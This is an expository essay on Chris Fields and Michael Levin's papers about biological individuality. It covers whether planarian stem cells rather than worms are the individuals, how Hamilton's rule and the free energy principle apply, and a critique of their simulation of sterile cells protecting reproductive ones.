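# Chris Fields and Michael Levin on Multicellularity, Individuality and Composite Agents

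## The question Fields and Levin ask, and the ideas they start from

An animal's body consists of cells that are each alive. They take in food, keep their chemistry in order and, in many cases, divide. Yet biologists treat the body as the living individual and the cells as its parts. In joint papers beginning in 2018, Chris Fields and Michael Levin ask when this is justified, and why cells that could live alone came to live in bodies. Fields is a theorist, and Levin is a biologist with a laboratory at Tufts University.

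In *Are Planaria Individuals?* (2018), Fields and Levin ask whether a freshwater flatworm or its stem cells should count as the individual. In *Somatic multicellularity as a satisficing solution to the prediction-error minimization problem* (2019), they ask what could lead a cell to spend its resources on offspring that cannot reproduce. *Why isn’t sex optional?* (2020) is about how some animals lost the ability to reproduce by splitting or budding and came to depend on sex. In *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?* (2020), they ask whether evolution, like a growing embryo, tends towards the same outcomes from different starting points. In *Scale-Free Biology* (2020), they ask how biology looks if one treats all of life as a single dividing cell lineage. The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers* lists a fourth two-author paper from 2020, on whether regeneration retraces evolutionary history.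 In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (2022), they ask whether skill at navigating a space, such as physical space or a space of possible body shapes, can be a common measure of cognition in very different bodies.

### Why biologists argue over what to count

Nobody needs a theory to count cows, but fungi are harder to count. In the early 1990s, a team of biologists found high levels of genetic identity in fungus samples from a large area of Michigan. They argued that the samples all belonged to one organism that weighed more than ten tons and was over 1,500 years old. Other scientists have disputed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* points out that more data about the fungus would not end the argument, because it also depends on what one means by an organism.

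The argument matters to evolutionary theory because natural selection works through differences in how many offspring individuals leave, so anyone who measures fitness has to know what counts as an offspring. The Michigan fungus's spread through the forest is growth if the whole fungus is one individual, but if each patch is an individual, the spread is reproduction and the fungus has a great many offspring instead of none. The philosopher of biology Ellen Clarke makes the general case in *The Problem of Biological Individuality* (2010), and lists thirteen properties that biologists and philosophers have proposed as the mark of an individual, including genetic make-up, a boundary in space, passage through a bottleneck in the life cycle and the rejection of foreign tissue. These properties can lead to different counts. Identical twins are one individual by a strict genetic test but two by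 the spatial test.

Part of the difficulty is that new kinds of individual have evolved over time. Single cells existed long before mice, so at some point groups of cells must have become what biologists now count as one individual. In a 1995 book, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used the term "major evolutionary transitions" for such events, in which free-living units join and become parts of a larger unit. Genes joined into genomes, two kinds of simple cell merged into the complex cell with a nucleus, cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers.

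West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a completed transition: the parts can reproduce only as members of the whole, and conflict among them is negligible. Many groups meet only one condition. Members of *Melipona* bee colonies depend on the colony to reproduce, but too many of their young compete to become queens. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but their queens can still breed if the soldiers are removed. Humans meet neither condition by these criteria. Once a transition is complete, according to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, selection acts on the whole and no longer on the individual parts. Fields and Levin doubt that this shift in selection was ever completed in animals.

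### Cooperation, conflict and relatedness

To compare a cell with the body around it, Fields and Levin need a test that applies to both. They take it from David Queller and Joan Strassmann, biologists at Washington University in St. Louis, who proposed in *Beyond society* (2009) calling something an organism when its parts cooperate almost unanimously and conflict very little. Queller and Strassmann's lecture slides, *What is an organism?*, place living groups on a chart with cooperation on one axis and conflict on the other. A mouse and a honeybee colony both count as organisms because they have high cooperation and low conflict. Human societies cooperate enough but have too much conflict. The members of an ordinary aphid clone have little conflict but also do little for one another, so the clone is only a "simple group".

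Fields and Levin adopt a comparative version, in which a biological individual is a living system with more internal cooperation and less internal conflict than its parts or any larger system it belongs to. A bee and its colony can both count as organisms on the chart, but they cannot both qualify under the comparative test, because each would need more cooperation and less conflict than the other. In any hierarchy of cells, bodies and colonies, then, at most one level is the individual, and there may be none if the level with the most cooperation is not also the level with the least conflict.

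The test provides no unit for measuring cooperation, and it describes a group at only one moment. In *Contextual organismality*, Diaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016) object that placing a group at a single point on the chart treats it as more or less static, when some groups form and dissolve as circumstances change. Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, can live alone for many generations and gather into one fruiting body only when conditions turn harsh.

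For predicting where cooperation will be high, biologists have a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours a costly act of help when

rb − c > 0

Here c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, a measure of genetic similarity that equals 1 for clones. A gene for helping loses copies through the offspring the helper forgoes and gains copies through the recipient's extra offspring, to the extent that the recipient carries the same gene. Suppose a cell gives up 2 offspring so that its neighbour can have 3 more. If the two are clones, rb − c is 3 − 2 = 1, and selection favours helping. If r is 0.5, rb − c is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and selection does not favour helping.

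A large enough benefit can make up for low relatedness in a single act of help, but West and colleagues hold that it cannot replace high relatedness in a major transition, because conflict over which cell reproduces can remain even when Hamilton's rule is satisfied. If b is raised to 5 in the same example, a helper with r = 0.5 gains 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. But if the neighbour gives up reproduction instead, the first cell gains 5 offspring of its own and loses 2 of its neighbour's, each worth half as much to it, for a total of 4. Selection on each cell therefore still favours leaving the sterile role to the other. Between clones, the total is 3 whichever cell goes without offspring, so this conflict does not arise.

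A single-cell bottleneck removes most of that conflict. If a body starts from one fertilised egg, all its cells descend from that egg and r is 1, apart from new mutations. Mutations may make a parent's cells differ, but these differences don't build up inside bodies over the generations because each new body starts from one egg. In line with this theory, West and colleagues report that obligate multicellularity, in which the cells cannot go back to living alone, has evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division. Gathering cells from different places, as slime moulds do, has produced only part-time multicellularity.

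The bottleneck is a cause of cooperation but not part of its definition. Queller and Strassmann count clonality and development from a single cell among the traits an organism can do without. In their slides, they insist that relatedness explains cooperation, but that whether something is an organism depends on what its parts actually do. An animal that never passes through a single-cell stage is a good test of how much this distinction matters.

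### The accounts that Fields and Levin oppose

Queller named the two main routes to a larger individual after words in the motto of the French Revolution. In a *fraternal* transition, the members are relatives of the same kind, such as the cells of a body or the ants of a colony. Their first advantage is scale. Kinship limits conflict, and some members can give up reproduction because others carry the same genes. In an *egalitarian* transition, the members are unrelated and differ in kind. The textbook case is the complex cell, whose energy-producing mitochondria descend from a bacterium that once lived independently. The first advantage of this kind of transition is a division of labour. Conflict is limited because neither partner can do without the other, and each continues to reproduce.

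The evolution of the multicellular body was a fraternal transition. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives the standard account: offspring cells stayed attached to a parent cell, and because the group was a clone, no conflict prevented it from becoming a body. Bourke classes somatic cells, the body cells that leave no descendants in the next generation, as altruists in Hamilton's sense because they forgo offspring and help the germline, the lineage that makes eggs and sperm.

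Put more loosely, the cells of a body have a "contract", and Fields and Levin treat this as the common answer. Each cell gives up its own reproduction in return for the benefits of belonging to the group, and a cancer cell cheats by starting to divide again. Fields and Levin complain that the mechanism behind this bargain, whatever makes the cells stop dividing, has remained unclear. They propose that reproductive cells impose sterility on their offspring and shelter behind them.

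Fields and Levin call both the fraternal and egalitarian models "aggregation-based", which is not quite fair to the fraternal one. In Bourke's account of that model, a parent cell divides and its offspring stay with it, so no separate cells aggregate. Fields and Levin start from the same place. They disagree with Bourke more narrowly, about whether a body cell is sterile because selection favours its helping other cells or because another cell forces it to be. The difference is hard to see in a perfect clone, since under Hamilton's rule the body cell has no separate interest for another cell to override. It starts to matter once mutation has made the cells of one body differ.

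### Free energy, from the beginning

Fields and Levin propose that major transitions are driven by the need of every living system to reduce uncertainty about its surroundings. On the standard view, these transitions happen because selection favours more cooperation. Fields and Levin use the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who claims that systems which persist behave as if they minimise a quantity called variational free energy (VFE).

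To survive, a single cell in a pond has to keep its internal chemistry within narrow limits, a condition biologists call homeostasis. Things outside the cell threaten those limits, but they affect it only through signals at its surface. Here s stands for the hidden state of the surroundings and o for the observation, the signal that arrives. The cell's make-up amounts to a model of how likely each state is and how likely each signal is in each state. For example, a cell that keeps few repair enzymes in effect expects damage to be rare, though words like "expect" don't imply thought here.

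The free energy of an observation is then

F = D_KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

In the last term, p(o) is the probability, under the model, of getting this signal from any cause, and −ln p(o) is the signal's *surprise*. A signal that was certain has a surprise of zero, and less probable signals have more. Surprise is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

The first term measures the error in the cell's estimate of its surroundings. p(s|o) is the probability of each state once the signal has arrived, given by Bayes's rule, and q(s) is the cell's current estimate. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all states of q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s|o)]. It is zero when the estimate is right and positive otherwise, so F is an upper bound on the surprise. The bound is useful because calculating p(o) directly means summing over every possible cause of the signal, which is infeasible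 in a complicated world. A system can instead lower F step by step using only its model and its current estimate.

Suppose the cell expects safety with probability 0.9 and danger with probability 0.1. A chemical danger signal arrives with probability 0.2 if the surroundings are safe (a false alarm) and 0.8 if they are not. The probability of the signal is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and its surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats. The absence of the signal has probability 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30 nats.

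Suppose the signal comes. By Bayes's rule, the probability of safety drops to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. If the cell's estimate stays at 0.9, the divergence is 0.12 and F is 1.47. If the estimate moves to 0.69, the divergence is zero and F falls to 1.35. Revising the estimate further can't lower F, because it can't make this signal less surprising. But the cell can change which signals come next, for instance by swimming away. If the model stays fixed and the cell moves to water where the signal comes one time in twenty instead of roughly one in four, its average surprise falls from 0.57 nats to 0.35.

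In *active inference*, a system reduces its prediction error either by revising its expectations or by acting to make the world fit them.

A cell can have low surprise even while it is being poisoned. If the cell instead starts by giving danger a probability of 0.9, the danger signal has probability 0.74 and a surprise of 0.30. The principle connects with survival only if the cell's model favours the conditions in which it can live. Fields and Levin therefore follow Friston in treating continued homeostasis as an organism's most basic expectation, and they extend homeostasis to include dividing at the rate the environment allows. They also use the VFE "of the environment" as shorthand for, roughly, its unpredictability. In the formula, however, F depends on the model as much as on the world, so the same pond can be predictable to one cell and unpredictable to another.

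All of this assumes a boundary between the system and its surroundings. A *Markov blanket*, a term from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of states that forms this boundary. Given the states of the blanket, the inside and the outside are statistically independent. For the cell in the pond, the blanket is its membrane, including the receptors and channels set into it. A toxin in the water can alter the chemistry inside only through the membrane. Someone who knew exactly what every receptor and channel was doing at a given moment would learn nothing more about the cell's interior at that moment by measuring the water. The two sides still influence each other constantly through the blanket. Because the definition is about statistical dependence and doesn't require a particular material, a layer of other cells could also serve as a blanket.

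## The planarian worm: are its stem cells the real individuals?

Planarians are small freshwater flatworms with a brain, two eyespots, paired nerve cords and a branching gut. Some strains never reproduce sexually. A worm from one of these strains reproduces by stretching until its body rips in two. Over the next week or two, the head piece grows a new tail and the tail piece grows a new head. Both new worms begin as large pieces of the old one, so the life cycle has no egg and no single-cell bottleneck.

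The regrowth depends on stem cells called neoblasts, the only cells in the worm that divide. In *Are Planaria Individuals?* (*Evolutionary Biology*, 2018), Fields and Levin say neoblasts make up about 20% of the worm's cells. As nerve, muscle and gut cells die, the offspring of neoblasts replace them, so the whole animal renews itself within weeks, according to Rink's *Stem cell systems and regeneration in planaria* (2012).

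An asexual planarian reproduces by splitting in two, and both pieces contain neoblasts, its stem cells. Any mutation that a neoblast survives can therefore pass into the next worm, whereas a mutation in a mouse's skin cell is lost when the mouse dies. Selection could act on neoblasts over many generations of worms, which is why Fields and Levin ask whether the neoblasts are the individuals.

### The evidence about neoblasts

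Fields and Levin claim that neoblasts vary genetically, that they migrate, that their lineages are effectively immortal and that each can act autonomously.

The argument depends mostly on genetic variation within the worm, since without it the worm would be a clone like any other body. Fields and Levin's main evidence is a colony of *Dugesia japonica*. In *Unusually Large Number of Mutations in Asexually Reproducing Clonal Planarian Dugesia japonica* (2015), Nishimura, Hosoda and colleagues describe founding the colony from a single worm and letting it reproduce only by splitting for more than 20 years. They found protein-changing differences in 74% of the genes for which they could predict a usable protein sequence, yet the worms still looked and behaved normally.

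But Nishimura and colleagues sequenced pooled samples, not single worms. They extracted RNA from a pool of at least 800 heads and from pools of regenerating pieces, and DNA from 200 worms ground up together. They found five versions of one stretch of a gene, although a cell with two sets of chromosomes can carry at most two. The pool therefore contained genetically different cells, but these could have come from different worms, each genetically uniform. Fields and Levin need variation within worms, because only neoblasts that share a body can compete over it.

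Better evidence came seven years after their paper. In *Variation in phenotype, genotype, and somatic diversity among asexual Schmidtea mediterranea planarians*, Kershenbaum, Ireland and colleagues (2025) individually sequenced worms that came from four founders in a laboratory strain of another species. If every cell in a worm carries a mutation on one of its two chromosome copies, about half of the DNA readings at that spot show the mutation. A lower share means that only some cells carry it.

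The four lineages fell into two groups. In one group, its unique mutations appeared in 46% of readings on average, close to what a genetically uniform body would give. In the other, the average was 16%, which corresponds to a mutation in about a third of the worm's cells. Fields and Levin were right that one worm can contain genetically different neoblasts. The amount of genetic variation within a worm differs greatly even within one strain, though shallower sequencing of the more uniform group may have hidden some rare mutations.

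Biologists long disagreed about whether neoblasts migrate. Fields and Levin rely on experiments from 2012 in which neoblasts stayed in place when radiation killed the cells in another part of the worm, but moved towards a wound. They infer that splitting mixes the worm's neoblast lineages, because each split makes a wound where neoblasts from several lineages gather, and the regrown part contains descendants of them all.

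Kershenbaum and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that neoblasts mostly move short distances, so related ones stay close together and a split sends different lineages into different worms. To see how many mutations are passed on, they let a worm split, sequenced the head piece, waited for the tail to regrow and split again, and sequenced the new head. Each head had 111 newly detected mutations on average, and only about 9% of these appeared in the next head. Some of the mutations that did not reappear may be sequencing errors, although their pattern did not differ clearly from that of established mutations. If the figure is roughly right, splitting reduces the genetic differences among a worm's cells, as a single-cell bottleneck does, though less completely.

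Another of their experiments suggests that this depends on where the neoblasts are. They separated a donor worm into loose cells and injected about 50 of them into each of 180 worms whose stem cells they had killed with radiation. Two worms survived, and their descendants had as much internal diversity as the donor's strain. A tail contains far more than 50 cells, so splitting can filter out variation only if related neoblasts are close together.

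The claim of immortality is about lineages, since single neoblasts die. Laboratory lineages have lasted for decades, and wild ones for much longer. Brand, Patil and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Stepwise emergence of recombination suppression precedes fissiparous asexuality* that the asexual strain of *S. mediterranea* separated from its sexual relatives between 170,000 and 400,000 years ago. Some neoblast lineages therefore last, as does the germline in any living species. Many others may leave few or no descendants whenever a worm regrows. In a related species, Póti, Szüts and Vermezovic (2024) found signs that most cells of a regenerated worm descend from a small number of stem cells, as reported in *Mutational profile of the regenerative process and de novo genome assembly*.

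The most dramatic evidence is for autonomy. *Q&A: What is regeneration, and why look to planarians for answers?* explains that a worm can live for several weeks after radiation has killed its neoblasts, but cannot regrow anything. Experimenters have transplanted a single neoblast into such a worm and seen it rebuild the whole animal. This rarely works, and Kershenbaum and colleagues turned to injecting 50 cells because a few hundred attempts with single cells had failed. Not every neoblast can do it, either. Molina and Cebrià (2021) write in *Decoding Stem Cells* that only some are pluripotent, meaning able to produce every kind of cell, while others have begun to specialise. Researchers still dispute how fixed that specialisation is.

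A neoblast may be fairly independent of other neoblasts, but it still depends on the body, and a transplanted one receives signals from its host. Fields and Levin accept that the signals which start regrowth and mark the head and tail ends probably come from specialised cells, not from other neoblasts. Position matters too, since neoblasts that will produce eye cells form only in roughly the front third of the animal, according to *map3k1 is required for spatial restriction of progenitor differentiation in planarians* (2026). In *Stochastic cell-intrinsic stem cell decisions control colony growth in planarians* (2025), colonies grown from single neoblasts fit a model in which neoblasts don't communicate with one another, but the model fails for ordinary tissue maintenance, probably because of feedback.

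### From the evidence to the verdict

Fields and Levin use relatedness to apply their comparative test of cooperation and conflict. They reason that the neoblasts in one worm carry different mutations, so their relatedness is below 1. Under Hamilton's rule, there should then be less cooperation and more conflict among them than within any single neoblast. The same applies to the whole body, since it consists of the offspring of different neoblasts. They conclude that the neoblast, not the worm, is the individual.

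If the neoblasts are the individuals, the worm is their habitat. They build it out of offspring that cannot reproduce, and it expands when a worm splits. Fields and Levin even treat all living asexual worms of a species as one habitat with one large population of neoblasts. Each neoblast lineage has members in many worms, so the death of one worm does the lineage little harm. All the lineages benefit from maintaining the habitat, but each would also benefit from making it suit its own members better.

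Fields and Levin compare this to a queen ant living among her sterile daughters. The comparison breaks down because a worm has many stem cells in the queen's role, and they belong to different lineages. Each produces only some of the worm's other cells, and none needs the other stem cells to reproduce.

Some insect colonies, however, have several queens. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that colonies with several queens, or with one queen and many fathers, evolved only after sterile workers had appeared in colonies founded by a single pair. By then a worker could not leave to found its own colony, so the colony could tolerate lower relatedness.

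That history matters because Fields and Levin describe planarians as intermediate forms that have "not yet" completed the transition to multicellular individuality. For asexual *S. mediterranea*, at least, this gets the order wrong. Brand and colleagues trace the strain to sexual ancestors, which developed from fertilised eggs and so had a single-cell bottleneck that was later lost. A worm like this might be losing its individuality, or it might be an individual that no longer needs the bottleneck, but it isn't a group of cells becoming an individual for the first time.

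Fields and Levin draw on the worm for a general model of how bodies evolved, which they call "imperial". In this model, a reproductive cell suppresses reproduction in its offspring and then "farms" them for resources, whereas the standard account treats body cells as altruistic. They speculate that complete suppression may help explain why animals with such stem cells regenerate so well and seem to get few tumours.

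The planarian evidence is compatible with this but doesn't favour it. Altruism and suppression both predict a body of non-dividing cells around a smaller number of dividing ones. An experiment could tell them apart by finding a signal from neoblasts that stops their daughters from dividing, and showing that the daughters divide when the signal is removed. Fields and Levin report no such experiment. The limits on division they discuss act on the neoblasts themselves. When experimenters block the planarian versions of two mammalian tumour-suppressor genes, p53 and PTEN, the neoblasts multiply abnormally and the worms can die.

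### A simulation of six lineages

Fields and Levin also built a computer model of what would happen if neoblast lineages competed freely. Each square on a grid stands for a small volume of the worm, and six lineages start scattered at random among other cells. At every step some cells turn over and some neoblasts migrate. The user can change how much faster the fitter lineages reproduce, and how strongly particular regions favour the survival of particular lineages.

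The grid stayed stable when fitter lineages had a 20% advantage, even with an absolute regional bias. With a 60% advantage and no regional bias, competition became winner-take-all. Some squares flipped rapidly from one dominant lineage to another, and in others every lineage died. Fields and Levin then mapped which combinations of the two settings were stable, unstable or mixed, using 200 runs of 120 steps each. They conclude that real worms must actively suppress competition between neoblasts once it passes some limit.

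The model shows that seemingly modest differences in reproduction rate could destroy a body made this way. Fields and Levin had no measurements of how much faster one neoblast lineage reproduces than another, so it is unclear whether the differences in real worms are anywhere near large enough to do this. If the real difference is 5%, the model gives no reason to expect instability, or to think that suppression is needed.

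The grid also never splits or competes with other grids. A real worm whose neoblasts ran out of control would probably leave fewer descendants than its neighbours, and Howe and colleagues count this selection between bodies among the main checks on selfish cells.

### Is there conflict inside the worm?

Fields and Levin inferred cooperation and conflict in worms from relatedness rather than measuring either, which is a strange way to apply a definition based on what the parts do.

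The inference would also rule out mice as individuals if any relatedness below 1 were enough, because mutation lowers relatedness in every animal body, even one that grew from a single egg. Howe and colleagues explain that the relevant measure is relatedness at the gene behind the behaviour in question. Two neoblasts can share almost their entire genome, but if one has a new mutation that makes it divide faster, its relatedness to its neighbour at that gene is zero. The 74% figure is therefore a poor guide to conflict, since one mutation in the wrong gene might cause more conflict than thousands of harmless differences.

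Competition between cells isn't necessarily conflict, either. In developing fruit flies, healthier cells routinely replace weaker ones. Howe and colleagues don't call this conflict, because the cells are clones and the weaker ones also gain inclusive fitness, in Hamilton's sense, when the best cells build the body.

Competition among neoblasts may help keep planarians healthy. In the *D. japonica* colony, about half of the single-letter mutations in protein-coding sequences changed a protein, compared with the roughly 80% expected from random mutation, so selection had probably removed many harmful ones. Brand and colleagues found surprisingly few harmful mutations in asexual *S. mediterranea*, and they don't think the strain's youth fully explains this. They suggest that healthier neoblasts may outcompete neighbours that carry harmful mutations. If they are right, some of the competition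 that Fields and Levin treat as evidence against the worm's individuality is good for the worm. This is still a hypothesis, and Brand and colleagues list the rise and fall of lineages inside a worm as a question for future research.

Real conflict would mean a lineage that spreads inside worms while making them less likely to survive or reproduce. Biologists have found cheats of this general kind in the sea squirt *Botryllus*, whose colonies can fuse. After fusion, some strains stop contributing to the body and persist only in the reproductive organs and the stem cells of the blood. Kershenbaum and colleagues write that nobody has yet described selfish cells in an animal that reproduces only by splitting.

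In their own data, the worms with more internal diversity split less often and died more often, which hints at selfish neoblasts. But that is only one of several possible explanations. These worms had also lost the second version of many genes, which can expose harmful mutations that a healthy copy would have masked.

*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (2024) compared many kinds of organism and found that those with a strict single-cell bottleneck had no more cells or cell types than those that reproduce by fission. This also counts against the idea that bodies without a bottleneck are badly integrated.

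Planarians regrow the same anatomy almost without fail, even as their genomes diverge. Fields and Levin call this a conundrum and leave it unexplained. It is awkward for their verdict, because lineages with diverging genes keep cooperating to build one body plan, generation after generation.

The only lasting exception they know of came from disrupting communication between the worm's cells, not from a mutation. Experimenters did this partly by blocking the channels between neighbouring cells, and some worms regrew with a head at each end. The two-headed form persisted through later rounds of regrowth. This suggests that the body plan depends partly on the state of the worm's tissues, not only on the genes of its neoblasts.

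Recent work makes it harder to argue that neoblasts restore the body plan by themselves. In *Planarian progenitor responses to injury are not specific to missing tissue identity*, Pellegrini and Reddien (2026) injured worms near organs such as the pharynx (the feeding tube) without damaging the organs, and the supply of new cells to those organs still rose. Neoblasts apparently don't match their output to what is missing.

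### Evolutionary and physiological individuals

Philosophers of biology often distinguish two meanings of "individual". An *evolutionary* individual is a unit that selection acts on, because it reproduces and passes on differences that affect how well it does. A *physiological* individual is a unit that keeps itself alive through parts that depend on one another. A mule is a physiological individual even though it almost never has offspring.

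A planarian worm is plainly a physiological individual. It moves and feeds as one animal, and Rink reports that it grows and shrinks with its food supply while keeping its proportions across up to a 50-fold range of sizes. Neoblasts do badly outside the worm. *Pluripotency retention and exogenous mRNA introduction in planarian stem cells in culture* (2023) reports that about one in 300 neoblasts divided during their first day in a suitable culture, and that their number did not noticeably rise. Fields and Levin accept that a neoblast probably needs a body. They could reply that a tapeworm also needs a host and is still an individual. But unlike neoblasts, tapeworms don't build their host, and the host can live without them.

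The transplants by Kershenbaum and colleagues show how much the two meanings can differ. They irradiated worms from a sexual strain and injected them with cells from an asexual one. In the two worms that survived, the injected cells took over, and the worms began to reproduce by splitting. Physiologically, each worm lived through the change, but for Fields and Levin, one population of neoblasts died out and another moved into its habitat.

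Their verdict is about evolutionary individuals, and Ellen Clarke has a more useful test for those than relatedness. In *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013), Clarke defines an individual by its mechanisms. *Policing* mechanisms limit selection among its parts, and *demarcating* mechanisms maintain or increase selection between it and others like it. A single-cell bottleneck does both, but other mechanisms can have the same effects, so an animal without a bottleneck may still be an individual.

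Planarians seem to have some of these mechanisms. Their specialised cells don't divide, so a mutant skin cell cannot spread, and tumour-suppressor genes restrain the neoblasts. If splitting passes on only about 9% of new mutations through the tail, it also reduces variation inside worms and increases variation between them. Worms also differ in ways that selection could act on. Kershenbaum and colleagues followed thousands of worms for two and a half years and found that the descendants of some founders split more often and survived better than those of others.

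Fields and Levin could reply that these are differences between populations of neoblasts. That is possible, but so far they have shown only that asexual worms lack the usual protection against internal conflict. They haven't shown that there is enough conflict to make the neoblast, rather than the worm, the main unit of selection. To find out, someone would have to follow the neoblast lineages inside a worm through many splits and check whether the ones that spread harm the worm. This is currently difficult because Kershenbaum and colleagues had to kill a worm to get enough DNA to sequence.

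## A simulated cell that builds itself a body

The planarian evidence does not explain why a cell that can reproduce would use food to produce offspring that cannot. In their 2019 paper on somatic multicellularity, Fields and Levin use a growth equation, a simulation and an argument about networks to try to show how this could be an advantage, even though each sterile daughter seems to waste a division.

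Fields and Levin start with a single cell threatened by predators, toxins or disease. In active inference terms, it can either revise its expectations or act on the world. Bacteria mostly do the first, by changing their genomes, often with genes picked up from other bacteria. Cells with a nucleus can often swim or crawl away, but that only helps if there is somewhere safer to reach. They propose that when there isn't, a reproductive cell does best to surround itself with sterile copies of itself. These copies are the most predictable neighbours available, because they are built like the cell and, since they cannot divide, cannot respond to changing conditions by putting their resources into their own offspring.

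### When protection pays

Fields and Levin describe a population by r, the factor by which it grows in one division cycle:

r = (1 + αa)(1 − βb)

The first bracket represents births and the second represents survivors. The parameters a and b describe the surroundings, where a is the supply of resources for reproduction and b is lethality, the chance that a fully exposed cell dies during the cycle. The parameters α and β describe the cells, where α is how efficiently they turn available resources into offspring and β is how exposed they are. All four run from 0 to 1, and β = 0 means complete protection.

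A population survives if r is at least 1. Dividing (1 + αa)(1 − βb) ≥ 1 by 1 + αa gives 1 − βb ≥ 1/(1 + αa), which rearranges to

βb ≤ αa/(1 + αa)

Free-living cells that put everything into reproduction have α = β = 1. Even with the best possible resource supply (a = 1), the right-hand side is 1/2, so they die out once lethality passes 50%.

Suppose other cells spend half their resources on protection, so that α falls to 0.5 and β to 0.4. Over ten cycles with a = 1, the two populations multiply by these factors:

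| Lethality b | Exposed cells | Protected cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 57.7 |
| 0.3 | 28.9 | 16.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 0.66 |

The strategies do equally well when 2(1 − b) = 1.5(1 − 0.4b), which gives b ≈ 0.36. Above that lethality, protected cells leave more descendants, and their population can survive up to a lethality of about 83%.

The result depends heavily on how much protection the sacrifice provides, which the equation does not specify. Suppose giving up half the resources lowered β only to 0.8. The protected population would then die out at a lethality of 42%, lower than for the exposed population, so a body would never be an advantage.

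Fields and Levin call the switch from exposure to protection a phase transition, a term physicists use for abrupt changes such as freezing. But growth curves can cross without a phase transition. Here both curves pass smoothly through the crossing, and protected cells have only a small advantage just beyond it. At b = 0.4, r is 1.26 for protected cells and 1.2 for exposed ones, so the ratio of protected to exposed cells takes about 14 cycles to double. Selection would eventually complete the switch, but only if some protected cells already existed. Fields and Levin also identify the threshold with the survival condition, which for exposed cells gives b = 0.5, not 0.36.

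The equation doesn't specify what the protection consists of. An exact copy of the cell would protect it poorly, because the copy would die as often as the original and the cell would have to keep replacing it. Fields and Levin argue that sterile cells are hardier, since they need less food and can make protective materials or active defences instead of dividing. If they also live long, the cell rarely has to make new ones. A cell that needs one new protector every ten cycles has nine cycles left for ordinary reproduction.

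### Colonies on a grid

The simulation runs on a grid of 30 by 60 squares, each with room for one cell. Lethality rises from 0% at one end of the long side to 100% at the other. Fields and Levin scatter reproductive cells, which they call stem cells, over 5% of the squares and let them divide for 120 cycles. A stem cell needs an empty square beside it to divide, and each neighbouring stem cell cuts its resources by 20%. If the settings allow somatic cells, they shield any adjacent cells.

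Stem cells alone could not invade the half of the grid where lethality was above 50%, even with the best resources and no competition between neighbours. Somatic cells that halved their neighbours' exposure and were themselves 50% resistant allowed small colonies at lethalities of 50% to 75%. Somatic cells that protected their neighbours completely but were only 20% resistant allowed larger colonies, even above 75%.

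With complete protection and 50% resistance, colonies spread over the whole grid. But Fields and Levin also raised the resource supply from 0.8 to 1 and cut the share of sterile offspring from 50% to 25% in that run, so the hardier somatic cells may not fully explain the improvement.

Stem cells enclosed by somatic cells were stuck until a neighbour died. Most of the stem cells that then moved into dangerous squares died before reproducing. But in some runs, a stem cell and the somatic cells around it split off from a large colony and started a new one, which looks a little like a body reproducing.

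Fields and Levin set both the protection and the share of sterile offspring by hand. A stem cell next to a fully protective somatic cell has no chance of dying, however lethal its square, so success in the most lethal conditions is almost an assumption. The resource settings are also generous, because each somatic neighbour raises a stem cell's resources by 20% on the grid, whereas protection uses up resources in the equation. The remaining disadvantages are the divisions used to produce sterile offspring and the space those offspring take up.

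The simulation shows that such bodies would be advantageous if cells could make them, but not that they would evolve. For that, lineages would have to inherit different shares of sterile offspring, starting from zero, and the share would have to rise over time. The simulation would also need to include freeloaders, stem cells that make no somatic cells of their own but gain protection by settling behind another stem cell's.

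Nothing on the grid calculates or minimises free energy either. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, by contrast, small units follow free-energy gradients and form Markov blankets made of smaller ones. That paper's comparison with real cells is mostly an analogy, but the boundaries at least emerge from the dynamics.

### From danger to prediction error

Fields and Levin describe a very simple cell to connect lethality with free energy. The cell predicts that its next input will be the same as its last. Its surroundings vary at random, and the input is their current state multiplied by the exposure β. As β falls, the input varies less and the prediction error shrinks. The cell dies if the error exceeds a threshold, Δ_lethal.

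They then set lethality b equal to Δ_lethal, which is backwards. A cell with a higher fatal level can tolerate larger errors, so it should die less often. The idea can still work once this is corrected. Suppose the surroundings take a new random value between 0 and 1 at each step, with all values equally likely, and an error above 0.5 is fatal. A fully exposed cell makes a fatal error in a quarter of steps, and a cell with β = 0.5 never does. Partial protection would be enough, which fits "satisficing" in the paper's title, meaning good enough to survive though not the best possible.

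A second error makes life in the open look harder than it is. Fields and Levin consider d independent dangers, any of which can kill, and say that survival is reasonably probable only if exposure is around 2^−d. They reach this figure by counting the combinations in which at least one prediction fails, but those combinations are not equally likely. If each danger kills with chance q, the cell survives all of them with probability (1 − q)^d. For d = 10, the cell has an even chance of survival at q ≈ 0.067. At q = 2^−10, or about 0.001, it would survive 99% of the time. More dangers do require more protection, but the risk a cell can tolerate from each falls roughly as 1/d, not exponentially.

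The paper also treats variational free energy (VFE) as a property of the environment, and infers that a threatening environment must have high VFE. But a cell that expects poison can have low VFE and still die. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, from later in 2019, Levin instead describes systems that optimise VFE by tuning their own internal states to predict what comes next.

### The body as a blanket that turns opaque

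Fields and Levin describe the somatic body as a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary around the reproductive cells, and draw it as a network. Nodes on one side stand for dangers, those on the other side for states of the protected cell, and those in between for states of the somatic cells. Links carry unpredictability from one node to the next. The blanket is "transparent" (β = 1) if every danger has a path to the cell, and "opaque" (β = 0) if none does.

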